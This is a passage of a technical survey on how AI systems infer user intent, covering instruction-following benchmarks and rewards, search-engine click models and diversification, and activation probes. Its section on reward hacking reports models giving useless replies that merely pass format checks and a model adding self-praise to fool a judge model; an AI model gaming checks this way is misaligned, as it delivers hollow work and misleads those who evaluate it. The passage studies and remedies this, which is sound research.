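### Rewards for requirements the user stated

Preference training got most of the attention in early 2023, but reinforcement learning with software checks, the next stage in Lambert's list, can also teach a model to follow instructions. The software checks requirements stated in the request, such as length or format, so no labeler has to decide which reply is better overall.

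*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard early test of instruction following. It has about 500 prompts containing 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using the keyword "AI" at least three times. Developers can also use these programs in training by setting the reward for each reply to the share of checks it passes. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reported that most models overfit to a small set of such requirements, and introduced IFBench to test models on types of requirement they were not trained on.

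No simple program can tell whether a reply has a friendly tone, so developers check requirements like this with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that a judge, usually another language model, applies to the reply. For *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts write 1,645 prompts, each with up to 20 criteria. For a request about hiking in the Ozarks, the criteria include whether the reply recommends five to eight hikes and lists them from shortest to longest. He, Li and colleagues also trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with a reward of 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, which raised its average score on AdvancedIF from 51.4 to 58.1 percent. A reward that gave partial credit raised it only to 53.6 percent.

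Two tests from late 2026 are harder in different ways. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads several requirements over a conversation and checks whether the final reply meets all of them. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on drafting documents, usually with separate requirements for each section, including what it must cover.

| Test | Who or what checks | What the score measures | Best model tested |
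|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Programs | Instructions followed | Several, near the maximum |
| AdvancedIF | Judge model | Prompts with every criterion met | GPT-5, 77.9% |
| ComplexIF, format tasks | Programs | Tasks with every requirement met | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 48.4% |
| ComplexIF, rubric tasks | Mostly judge models | Tasks with every criterion met | Claude Opus 4.6, 76.5% |
| LIFT-Bench | Programs and a judge model | Weighted share of requirements met | Kimi K3, 0.90 |

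The scores are not comparable across rows, and the ComplexIF results do not include the strongest models of late 2026. ComplexIF's format tasks are hard partly because they require unusual control over wording, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. Counted individually, models met 37.5 percent of the format requirements and 90.6 percent of the rubric criteria, which are closer to what users normally ask for. A rubric task has 6.8 criteria on average, so many tasks can contain at least one miss even when misses are rare.

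Rubric scores also depend on the judge. Xu and colleagues had three models judge the same replies and found that a model's score varied by 7.1 points on average, although the ranking of models hardly changed. In LIFT-Bench, the judge model, Gemma-4-31b, matched human annotations with an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Passing the check without answering

A reply can meet every stated requirement and still be useless. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found this in leading models on IFBench, in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received a request with no added requirement, it gave an explanation that three judge models rated 9.33 out of 10. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4." This reply passed the check, but the judges rated it 2.00.

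Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request without its added requirements, c the requirements and y the reply. Then

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x).

The last term is the same for every reply. The first term on the right concerns whether the reply meets the requirements, and the second concerns whether it is a likely reply to the request. A reward based only on programmatic checks leaves out the second term.

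Training with such a reward widens the gap. Across five small models or settings, Yoon and colleagues raised the average IFBench score from 26.98 to 44.93 percent, while the rated quality of replies fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Odd requirements may make some of this loss unavoidable, but they cannot explain all of it, because quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the original model had already passed the check.

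Goldstein and colleagues saw the same thing in Qwen2.5-7B. After 180 steps of training on format checks, its median reply had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5, and some replies contained little more than the required words. The model's IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 43.0 percent, but its AdvancedIF score fell from 39.2 to 37.4.

Two methods partly remedy this. Yoon and colleagues give a bonus to passing replies to which the original model assigns a reasonably high probability given the request alone. They also withhold all reward when a reply is too likely, because rewarding likelihood alone produced long, repetitive text. With this method, the average IFBench score rose to 34.64 percent, a smaller gain, but quality stayed at 4.59. Goldstein and colleagues include the required content among the criteria, and the same Qwen model trained on these criteria did not show the same collapse. Its score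 rose from 0.42 to 0.82 on their own test, but it gained only 0.9 points on AdvancedIF.

Models can exploit rubrics too. In early experiments by He and colleagues, the model learned to add statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which misled the judge. The researchers fixed this with a better-trained judge and two extra criteria, one of which is that the reply contains no such self-praise.

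### What the checks capture of intent

Stated requirements are part of user intent. In the data for InstructGPT's reward model, 26.3 percent of training requests contained explicit constraints other than safety constraints. For many of these, a direct check such as counting words is more dependable than a labeler's judgment, because it doesn't require guessing what the user meant.

Other parts of intent are harder to check. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* acknowledges that many requirements people give in practice have no easily verifiable answer, and that the requirements it uses can seem contrived. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that the text of a reply may not show whether the model followed instructions about how to do the work, such as reading each file individually. A checklist drawn only from the wording of a request also misses background standards that the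 user never thought to mention.

The checks also do little to establish which reading the user meant. Suppose the user writes, "How do I get rid of mint? Use fewer than 100 words." A word counter would pass short instructions for the garden, the computer or the kitchen. A rubric could require the reply to explain how to remove mint plants, but then the rubric's writer has made the same guess as the labeler.

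AdvancedIF avoids this problem in testing by having the same person write each prompt and its rubric, so the rubric writer knows what the request means. But to focus on instruction following, He and colleagues also avoided prompts with ambiguous intent. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles a request like the one about mint. Training required far more rubrics than experts could write, so a model generated them from the prompts. Like InstructGPT's labelers, that model had to infer the intent from the text.

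## How search engines infer what a searcher wants

OpenAI's labelers had to infer intent from the text of a request alone. A search company also has records of which results people opened after typing a query, how soon they came back and what they typed next. Several parts of matching-based retrieval deal with intent, and most of them depend on these records.

| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
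| Intent classifier | A query, sometimes with the address the searcher clicked | The kind of result the searcher wants |
| Click model | Counts of how often each result appeared at each rank and drew a click | An estimate of each result's appeal, corrected for rank |
| Feedback and rewriting | A query, plus results or earlier queries from the session | A new query |
| Clarification pane | A query, plus what past searchers did after typing it | A question with a few answers to click |
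| Diversification | Candidate pages and the probability of each reading | A list that covers several readings |

### Sorting queries by the kind of result they need

*A taxonomy of web search* (Broder, 2002) divides web queries into three classes. With a navigational query, the searcher wants to reach a particular site, as when someone types "compaq" to find the computer maker's home page. With an informational query, the searcher wants to read something already on one or more pages. With a transactional query, the searcher wants to do something on the web, such as shop or download a file.

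The query's class changes what makes a good list of results. Someone who types "haaretz", the name of a newspaper, probably wants that newspaper's site and would have little use for a list of Israeli newspapers, but many pages could be useful to someone who types "San Francisco".

Broder estimated the size of each class using a pop-up survey and a query log from the search engine AltaVista. The survey brought 3,190 usable replies from about 10 percent of the people who saw it, and Broder also read through 400 queries from the log. From the log, Broder estimated that 20 percent of queries were navigational, 48 percent informational and 30 percent transactional. The corresponding survey estimates were about 25, 39 and 36 percent. Broder considered the log figures very uncertain because inferring intent from a query is "usually a wild guess". The survey was also limited because Broder could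 not find a simple question that would separate informational from transactional searches.

Alexander, Kusa and de Vries (2022), in *ORCAS-I*, split the informational class into three: factual, where the searcher wants a specific fact; instrumental, where the searcher wants instructions; and "abstain", which covers all other informational queries. They then labeled 18.8 million pairs from Microsoft's Bing, each a query and the URL the searcher clicked, with rules instead of human annotators. A query containing "buy" counts as a vote for transactional, and one containing "how to" or "how do" counts as a vote for instrumental. Other rules use the click. A query that closely resembles the name of the site the searcher opened counts as a vote for navigational, and a click on wikiHow counts as a vote for instrumental. When rules disagree, the pair gets the majority label.

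On 1,000 queries that two specialists had labeled by hand, the rules were right 90.2 percent of the time with Broder's three classes and 78.3 percent with all five. With three classes, labeling every query informational would have scored 78.6 percent. The five-class result is more impressive, because always choosing the largest class would have scored only 36.4 percent. But that class was "abstain", for which Alexander and colleagues found no reliable pattern, and it covers 40 percent of the full dataset.

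The rules also depend heavily on the click, which a search engine doesn't have when it chooses the results. Without the clicked address, the rules identified only 35 percent of navigational queries, down from 73 percent. Models trained on the finished labels recovered some of that loss using only the query text.

"How do I get rid of mint?" contains "how do", so the rules would count it as instrumental. That label is correct for the gardener, the computer owner and the cook. It would help a search engine put instructions ahead of shops selling mint, but not choose between the three readings.

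### Correcting clicks for rank

If most people who type the mint query open pages about plants, that is evidence that the query usually refers to the plant. But people also open results because those results are at the top. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) concluded from an eye-tracking study that clicks are informative but biased (*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*).

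The position-based click model separates the two influences. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, call it a foundational model that remains relevant, and define it as

P(click | q, d, k) = θ(k) × ζ(q, d).

Here θ(k) is the probability that a searcher looks at rank k, and ζ(q, d) is the probability that result d attracts a searcher who typed query q and looked at d. The model assumes that θ depends only on the rank and ζ only on the query and the result.

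Suppose that everyone looks at rank 1 and a quarter of searchers look at rank 4 (invented numbers). Of those who look, 30 percent click a Linux page at rank 1 and 60 percent click a plant page at rank 4. In 1,000 searches, the Linux page gets 1,000 × 1 × 0.3 = 300 clicks, and the plant page gets 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 150. Judging by the raw counts, Linux seems to be the more common reading. Dividing each count by the chance that searchers looked at that rank, so that each click at rank 4 counts as four, gives 300 for Linux and 600 for the plant. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that rank can affect clicks more than relevance does, as it does in this example.

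Nobody can observe θ directly. The plant page's 150 clicks fit θ = 0.25 and ζ = 0.6 as well as they fit θ = 0.5 and ζ = 0.3. Researchers can tell these apart only if the same page appears at different ranks. If the plant page gets 600 clicks per 1,000 searches at rank 1 and 150 at rank 4, searchers are a quarter as likely to look at rank 4 as at rank 1. Researchers usually assume that everyone looks at rank 1, so this ratio is the probability that a searcher looks at rank 4.

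Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, obtained such data by changing the order of results on a major search engine. An easier method is to take the average click rate at each rank as θ, but Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, point out that this is biased because better pages tend to rank higher, so the average reflects their quality as well as their position.

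Comparisons between results are safer than absolute click counts. Joachims and colleagues found that preferences inferred from clicks were reasonably accurate on average. For example, if a searcher skips the second result and clicks the third, the third probably looked better. Like the rankings that trained InstructGPT's reward model, this evidence shows only which of two options a person preferred. But Chapelle and Zhang note that such pairs always favor the lower result, so a ranking trained on them tends to reverse the existing order.

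### What a click leaves out

A searcher decides whether to click before reading the page. A page titled "Get rid of mint for good" could attract gardeners, computer owners and cooks, but help only the gardeners. Chapelle and Zhang's model therefore gives each result a probability a of attracting a searcher who looks at it and a probability s of satisfying a searcher who clicks. The result's relevance is a × s. If the mint page attracts 90 percent of searchers but satisfies a third of those who click, its relevance is 0.3. A page with a plainer title that attracts 50 percent of searchers and satisfies 80 percent of those who click has a relevance of 0.4, although it gets fewer clicks.

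The model estimates s from clicks further down the list. It assumes that searchers read from top to bottom, stop once a page satisfies them, and otherwise continue to the next result with a fixed probability (0.9 fit the data best). A click on the fourth result is therefore a sign that an earlier click did not satisfy the searcher. The model also accounts for good results that get few clicks because the results above them are good too. In a test on 58 million search sessions, it predicted click rates at the top rank better than the position-based model did.

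In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of correcting for rank, using data from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The standard corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks but did not consistently improve the ranking as experts judged it. The choice of loss function and the information the model received about each page made a larger difference.

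One possible explanation is that the click model is wrong about how searchers behave. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) argues that the chance of a click also depends on the quality of the whole list, which the position-based model leaves out. Another is that the experts and the searchers wanted different things. Hager and colleagues note that expert labels may not match users' preferences, and experts, like OpenAI's labelers, have to guess what a stranger meant. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because neither clicks nor expert judgments measure intent directly.

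### When the searcher tries again

If someone types the mint query, gets a page of gardening advice and then types "remove linux mint", the second query shows that the first results failed and that the searcher meant the operating system. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, treat a similar query within about five minutes, or a click followed by a quick return to the results, as a sign of dissatisfaction. Aliannejadi and colleagues also say that repeating or rewording a query often means that the need is still unmet. But a person at Taylor's second level, who can't yet state the question clearly, may instead reword a query because the first results taught them the right term.

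Search engines can also change the query themselves. In relevance feedback, the searcher marks some results as useful, and the system adds words from those results to the query. If the computer owner marks a page about disk partitions, the new query might include "partition" and "boot", and garden pages would rank lower.

Few searchers mark results, so a variant called pseudo-relevance feedback assumes that the top results are relevant and adds words from them to the query. Anand, Setty and V (2023) point out in *Context Aware Query Rewriting for Text Rankers using LLM* that the quality of those results severely limits this method. If most of the top results for the mint query are about gardens, the system will add words such as "roots" and "soil". This helps the gardener but hurts the computer owner, because the pages they want now match a smaller share of the words in the query.

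Other methods replace words instead of adding them. Anand and colleagues describe systems that substitute synonyms found in query logs. Rewriting can also draw on earlier queries in the same session. *A Survey of Conversational Search* (Mo, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks "What is information retrieval" and then "Tell me some of its famous scholars". A traditional engine treats the second query as new, so it can't connect "its" to information retrieval and returns irrelevant results. A rewriting step would turn it into a query about famous scholars of information retrieval, which any search engine can handle. Developers now often use language models for this step.

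### A question above the results

Bing has also asked searchers what they mean. For some queries, it places a clarification pane between the search bar and the results, with a question and up to five answers that each start a new search when clicked. *MIMICS* (2020), which released data from these panes, says that Bing's software generates the questions and answers mainly from how people reworded past queries, what they clicked, the content of pages, and a catalog of entity types and relations. For example, if many people follow "mint" with "linux mint", "linux" is a natural answer to offer.

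Zamani and colleagues studied 74.6 million appearances of the pane, covering 5.5 million different queries. Searchers who typed a full question clicked on it 64 percent more often than others. Specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" drew far more clicks than general ones that would suit almost any query.

Searchers used the pane about twice as often for faceted queries, which have one meaning but several aspects, as for ambiguous queries, which have several meanings. This is surprising because a question would seem most useful when the meaning is unclear. Zamani and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous query often has one dominant meaning, which the top result already covers, so most searchers skip the question. If so, a question with a low click rate may still have helped the few who meant something else.

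In sessions where people used the pane, signs of dissatisfaction were 16.6 percent less common than on Bing overall. Zamani and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully representative, since many queries never trigger the pane. People who clicked on it may also have differed from those who did not. A randomized test would be hard to interpret because a click leads to a new query and a new page of results.

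Three trained annotators judged the panes for 2,000 queries, rating 6.4 percent good, 86.5 percent fair and 7.1 percent bad. They mostly chose "fair" because they could think of an intent that the answers left out. They rated the searches behind the answers much higher, with 89.1 percent good. So the system usually handled an intent well once the searcher had chosen it, but rarely listed every intent that people might have.

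Clicks on the answers are biased too. Zamani and colleagues compared panes that differed only in the order of two neighboring answers. When there were only two answers, the same answer got more clicks on the left than on the right in 56 percent of cases. Longer answers, which take up more space, also got more clicks.

### One list for several readings

A search engine can cover several readings without asking anything. The method is called diversification, and Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, turned it into a calculation. Their algorithm, IA-Select, aims to choose a set S of k pages that maximizes the probability that a searcher finds at least one useful page:

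P(S | q) = Σ P(c | q) × (1 − Π (1 − V(d | q, c))).

The sum runs over the readings c, and the product runs over the pages d in S. P(c | q) is the probability that someone who types q means c, and V(d | q, c) is the probability that page d satisfies a searcher who types q and means c. Each factor 1 − V is the probability that a page does not satisfy this searcher. The product is the probability that none of the pages do, and subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one does.

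In the mint example, the probabilities are 0.6 for the plant, 0.3 for Linux Mint and 0.1 for food. Suppose that each page has a 0.8 probability of satisfying a searcher who wants its topic, and never satisfies anyone else. Two plant pages then satisfy a searcher with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.576, while one plant page and one Linux page do so with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.72.

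IA-Select builds the list one page at a time, always taking the page that adds the most. The first plant page adds 0.48. After that, only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of all searchers are gardeners who still need help, so a second plant page would add 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096, while a Linux page adds 0.24. The first four choices are:

| Rank | Gain from a plant page | Gain from a Linux page | Gain from a food page | Choice | Searchers satisfied so far |
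|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 | Plant | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.24 | 0.08 | Linux | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.096 | 0.048 | 0.08 | Plant | 0.816 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.08 | Food | 0.896 |

The third place goes to a second plant page, although no page about food has appeared yet. A common reading that one page may have failed to satisfy can outweigh a rare one, because the objective doesn't reward variety for its own sake. The objective also doesn't divide places in proportion to how common each reading is. With ten places, a proportional list of six plant pages, three Linux pages and one food page would leave 2.2 percent of searchers unsatisfied. IA-Select would choose four plant pages, three Linux pages and three food pages, which would leave 0.4 percent unsatisfied.

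Choosing step by step in this way gives the best possible list when every page serves only one reading, but it may not when pages can serve several. Suppose two readings are equally likely, one general page satisfies either kind of searcher with probability 0.8, and two specialized pages each satisfy a different kind with certainty. IA-Select takes the general page first, so after two choices the probability of satisfying a searcher is 0.9, whereas the two specialized pages would have satisfied everyone. Agrawal and colleagues show that IA-Select's list always scores at least 63 percent of the best possible score.

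The formula assumes that pages with the same reading fail independently. Two pages that both tell the gardener to dig up the roots will probably fail the same people, in which case the second adds less than 0.096. The formula also assumes that one useful page is enough. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for someone who wants several opinions on a product.

IA-Select scored higher than three commercial search engines in a test on about 900 queries, using measures that average the quality of a list over the possible readings of a query. But this test used the same probabilities to build the lists and to score them. In a second test, crowd workers chose the reading they most associated with each of 200 queries and then rated the results. The gap was smaller in this test. Over the first five results, IA-Select scored 0.869 and a commercial engine scored 0.860.

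Seven workers judged each query, and they disagreed about the meaning of more than 70 percent of the queries. Agrawal and colleagues had picked queries with at least three possible topics, so the figure doesn't apply to queries in general. But it suggests that relying on a single labeler can hide a lot of disagreement.

### Lists, fixed documents and recorded choices

Most of these methods depend on a visible list of results, either directly or through the clicks that searchers made on earlier lists. A click is informative because the searcher could have chosen another result. Diversification works because a gardener can easily skip a Linux page, though searchers then have to look through results meant for other people, which Zamani and colleagues say can be frustrating.

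The documents also have to stay the same from one search to the next, because clicks from different people can be added together only if those people were offered the same page. In the plant example, estimating θ required the same page to appear at rank 1 and at rank 4.

The third requirement is a very large number of recorded choices. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the antitrust case against Google describes the company's records of what users click, how long they hover over a link and how quickly they leave a page. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes the court calling this data "the raw material that Google uses to improve search services". Google trains one system, Navboost, on 13 months of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, the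 court ordered Google to share some of its user data with qualified competitors.

Even so, many searches leave little evidence of what the searcher wanted. In the Baidu data that Hager and colleagues analyzed, 53 percent of sessions had no clicks. Some of those searchers may have given up, and others may have found the answer in the text shown under a result, but a missing click looks the same in both cases.

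Rare queries are harder still. The 1.8 million sessions in the Baidu training sample contained 1.4 million different queries, or about 1.3 sessions per query. *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market* reports that an expert for the plaintiffs in the Google case found that Bing had never received 99.8 percent of the phrases that Google had received one to four times. Research often excludes such queries. Chapelle and Zhang dropped queries with fewer than ten sessions, and Zamani and colleagues kept only panes that had appeared at least ten times for a query.

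A model can partly compensate for this by learning from features of the query and the page, so that clicks on common queries inform its estimates for rare ones. The estimates for rare queries are less certain, but most click models give only a single number. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis's model gives a range of likely values for each result's appeal, which can be wide when there is little evidence.

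## Why search methods do not carry over directly to systems that write answers

A chatbot usually has no list of results, no fixed documents to rank and no clicks to count. That alone might explain why its developers can't simply reuse what search companies have learned about intent. Ai, Dou and Zhang (2025) give a different reason in *Improving GenIR Systems Based on User Feedback*. They say that many methods exist for understanding intent in matching-based systems, but that this experience is difficult to apply directly to generative systems, "at least of today", because the internal knowledge structure of language models is still obscure. They recommend alignment, meaning further training such as instruction tuning and training on human feedback, as "one of the most direct and practical methods" for improving a system's understanding of intent.

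Ai and colleagues make this argument in a few sentences and don't test it, but other work can. If obscurity is the main obstacle, tools that reveal what a model has inferred should remove much of the difficulty, and search engines that are just as hard to inspect should have the same problem.

### Reading intent from activations

Diversification needs a probability for each reading, and engineers can look these probabilities up in a table and change them. If Linux Mint becomes more popular, they can raise its probability from 0.3 to 0.5, lower the other two and get a different list at the next search. A language model has no such table. The factor P(I | C) describes how the model behaves, but the software never calculates it as a separate number. It calculates activations, which are long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces for each token and passes to the next layer.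 Any information the model has about the user's intent must be somewhere in those lists.

A linear probe is a simple tool for finding it. Researchers record the activations z for texts with known labels, then fit a weight for each number in z so that the weighted sum separates one label from the other. For a new text, the probe estimates the probability of the label as σ(w · z + b), where w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ is the function used earlier to turn reward gaps into probabilities.

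In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to detect ambiguous questions. They paired questions such as "Who was the president in 1989?" with clearer versions such as "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" The probes told the two kinds apart 91 to 97 percent of the time. Probes that used a single neuron, or three for Llama 3.1 8B, did nearly as well. When the activations of those neurons were shifted, Llama asked for clarification or declined to answer about half the time on ambiguous questions it had always answered directly. The other two models did so 12 to 24 percent of the time.

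The probes' high accuracy may not reflect ambiguity alone. Each clear question is an unclear one with words added, so a probe could succeed by detecting longer questions or named places. Zhang and colleagues also ran their probes on 1,000 trivia questions, most of them unambiguous, and the probes classified 88.7 to 98.5 percent of them as clear. The probes therefore don't label every question ambiguous, but trivia questions tend to be detailed, so a probe that only measured detail might have done well too.

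Misleading wording can make probes less accurate. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to identify which capability a query calls for. With Llama 3.1 8B, they were 94 percent accurate on ordinary queries but only 60 percent accurate on 220 queries worded to mislead. A classifier that saw only the words fell from 83 to 39 percent, so the probes had picked up more than vocabulary, but not enough to be reliable.

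Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, controlled for wording more carefully. In each test message, someone shares a finished object, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions end with the same words, and only an earlier sentence shows which one the sender wants. The probe at the best layer of Qwen2.5-3B was right every time on phrasings it had not seen in training, while a classifier based on words did no better than chance. Probes also reached 99 percent on two base models, which fits the view that models learn much about intent in pretraining. In a harder version, the sender only hinted at the wish, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or was going into a portfolio. Accuracy was then 87 to 95 percent across six models, compared with 65 percent for the words alone.

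The replies didn't always match what the probes found. The table gives the share of replies in which the model respected a wish for recognition by not offering unrequested feedback. The last column covers replies written with steering, in which Kwon added a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations while the model wrote.

| Model | Wish respected by default | Wish respected with steering |
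|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Steering is the closest equivalent to changing an intent label in a search engine, but a crude one. When Kwon applied it to messages that asked for blunt criticism, the share of replies that gave any criticism fell from 77 to 7 percent in one Qwen model and from 80 to 12 percent in the other. Developers would therefore have to steer only when the probe indicates a wish for recognition. An explicit instruction in the prompt worked about as well as steering in Qwen2.5-3B (93 percent) and requires no access to activations. A vaguer instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" backfired, lowering the rate from 65 to 45 percent.

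Another of Kwon's tests looked at whether someone describing a difficulty wanted support or a solution, and there steering failed altogether. Probes could detect which one the person wanted 71 to 86 percent of the time, but shifting the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than random shifts of the same size. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the general point that a signal probes can read may have no influence on what the model does. There isn't the same doubt about whether a search engine's intent label has any influence, because engineers wrote the software that uses it.

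#### The model's picture of its user

Other tools detect what a model has inferred about the person making the request. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, which displays a chatbot's current estimates of its user's demographic traits beside the conversation, each with a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. If the user corrects an estimate, the chatbot rewrites its answer. These estimates are close to a label that people can inspect and change, although they cover traits such as gender and not what the user wants done.

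A probe or dashboard can show only what its designers decided to look for. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, instead trained a second language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, such as questions about hidden instructions that govern a model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for a question by training one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. They rewarded descriptions that allowed accurate rebuilding.

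The method helped Anthropic investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes misread users and answered their English prompts in Russian or another language. Well before the reply began, the descriptions mentioned a user whose first language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. The descriptions contain many false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for recurring themes and check them by other means.

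*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic doubt, that such descriptions may convey only what was in the input, which anyone could read directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably score well on their tests of the descriptions. The Russian case is better evidence because the prompts were entirely in English and the researchers needed to explain the model's mistake.

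These tools weaken the claim that a model's internals are too obscure to work with. Developers can check for an intent they have thought of in advance, and they sometimes discover an inference they didn't expect. But none of these experiments produced the input IA-Select requires, which is a list of possible readings of a new request with a probability for each. A developer has to think of the Linux Mint reading, for example, before training a probe to detect it. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) reports that ambiguity and underspecification differ markedly in a model's activations, so a probe for one may miss the other. Kwon notes that only the companies that build the leading closed models can see those models' activations.

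Developers can also work around the difficulty of seeing how a model interprets a request. They can run the model on the mint request 100 times and count how many replies concern plants, computers or food. The counts would show how often the model chooses each reading, but not how often users intend each one, since training may have exaggerated the most common reading. Alternatively, a separate classifier can choose a reading and add it to the prompt, which doesn't require knowing how the model works internally.

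### One answer for several readings

Suppose a generative system assumes the mint request is about the plant, and its instructions have the same 0.8 probability of satisfying a gardener as the pages in the earlier example. It then satisfies 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent of users, while IA-Select's first four results satisfied 89.6 percent. Aliannejadi and colleagues therefore consider it critical for a system that gives one answer to predict the intent with high confidence.

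But an answer can cover several readings, with a short paragraph on each. If each paragraph satisfies a share p of the users who meant that reading, the combined answer satisfies a share p of all users. It satisfies more users than the answer about the plant does whenever p is above 0.48, so the paragraphs can be much less helpful than full instructions. If 95 percent of users meant the plant, p would have to exceed 0.76. This calculation leaves out the time that gardeners spend reading the paragraphs about computers.

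For most questions, giving a single answer is a habit that developers could change. Models may already have some of the ability they would need, since *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that they can detect ambiguity to some extent, but their default answers don't reliably show it.

A written answer can also hide that the model chose one interpretation of the request. *ConDABench* (2025), which tests models on data analysis in conversation, gives the example of a user who asks for an "efficiency ratio". The model assumes this means output divided by input, but the user had another formula in mind. The result may be correct for the model's formula, so nothing looks wrong. A misunderstanding is easier to spot on a results page, where the titles show how the search engine interpreted the query.

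Covering every possibility gets harder when a request leaves out several details. The right advice about mint may depend on whether the gardener is willing to use weedkiller, whether the mint is in a pot and whether other herbs grow beside it. These three yes-or-no facts allow eight situations, which a few conditional sentences can cover. Ten such facts would allow 1,024, which is too many to cover that way.

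A system that acts for the user is even less able to cover several readings of a request. It can describe how to remove Linux Mint and how to dig up a plant in the same reply, but it can't delete a disk partition on the chance that this is what the user meant. If it acts before finding out which reading is right, it is necessarily guessing. A search engine doesn't have this problem because it leaves the action to the searcher.

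### Users who leave without a word

Search engines record clicks, but generative systems often record only abandonment, in which the user reads the answer and leaves. Aliannejadi and colleagues point out that a user who leaves may have got the answer they wanted or may have lost hope of getting it.

Let s be the share of users whom the answer satisfies, and let g be the share of the remaining users who give up silently. If all satisfied users leave without another message, the share of users who leave silently is

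s + (1 − s) × g.

Suppose the developers see that 80 percent of users leave silently. The system could be good, satisfying 80 percent of users, if none of the others give up (s = 0.8, g = 0). It could also be poor, satisfying only 20 percent, if three-quarters of the others give up (s = 0.2, g = 0.75). More records of the same kind won't distinguish these cases, just as more clicks at one rank couldn't separate a page's appeal from the effect of its position.

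A survey could estimate how many of the users who leave silently were satisfied. If 80 percent of users leave silently, and three-quarters of a random sample of them say they got what they wanted, then the share of all users who leave silently and satisfied, s, is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Amazon's Alexa Prize competition did something similar by asking people to rate a conversation when it ended. People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and only roughly 10 percent replied to Broder's pop-up. Surveys are costly, but in principle they can fill the gap that abandonment leaves in the data. Search engines have a milder version of this problem, since more than half of the Baidu sessions had no clicks.

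When users do write again, they can tell a system more than a click would. A user who replies "No, the operating system" has stated which meaning they intended. Ai and colleagues consider it a notable difference that generative systems receive more of this explicit feedback than older search did. But most conversations may not contain any. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations with language models that can search the web, on a public site where visitors compare the replies of two anonymous models. Only 22.4 percent went beyond one turn. The share could be higher elsewhere, since people testing models may be less inclined to continue than people with a problem to solve.

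Feedback on a chatbot is also harder to combine than clicks on a page, because users who make the same request may each receive a differently worded reply. Developers would first have to group the replies, for instance by the interpretation of the request that each one reflects, before comparing how often users objected to each interpretation. The grouping could introduce errors.

### Requests that the old classes do not fit

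Even with perfect records of behavior, the intent classes from web search would cover only part of what people ask chatbots to do. Broder's three classes describe people looking for a site to visit, a page to read or a place to shop. None of them fits well when someone pastes in an email and asks for a more polite version.

Miroyan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to sort the Search Arena prompts into nine classes, after checking that its labels agreed well with those of human annotators. Only 19.3 percent of the prompts were factual lookups, the class most like an ordinary web search, even though the site's search mode encourages people to ask things that require searching. The rest included requests for recommendations, analysis, guidance and creative writing. Factual prompts averaged 17.2 words, compared with 66.7 for the others.

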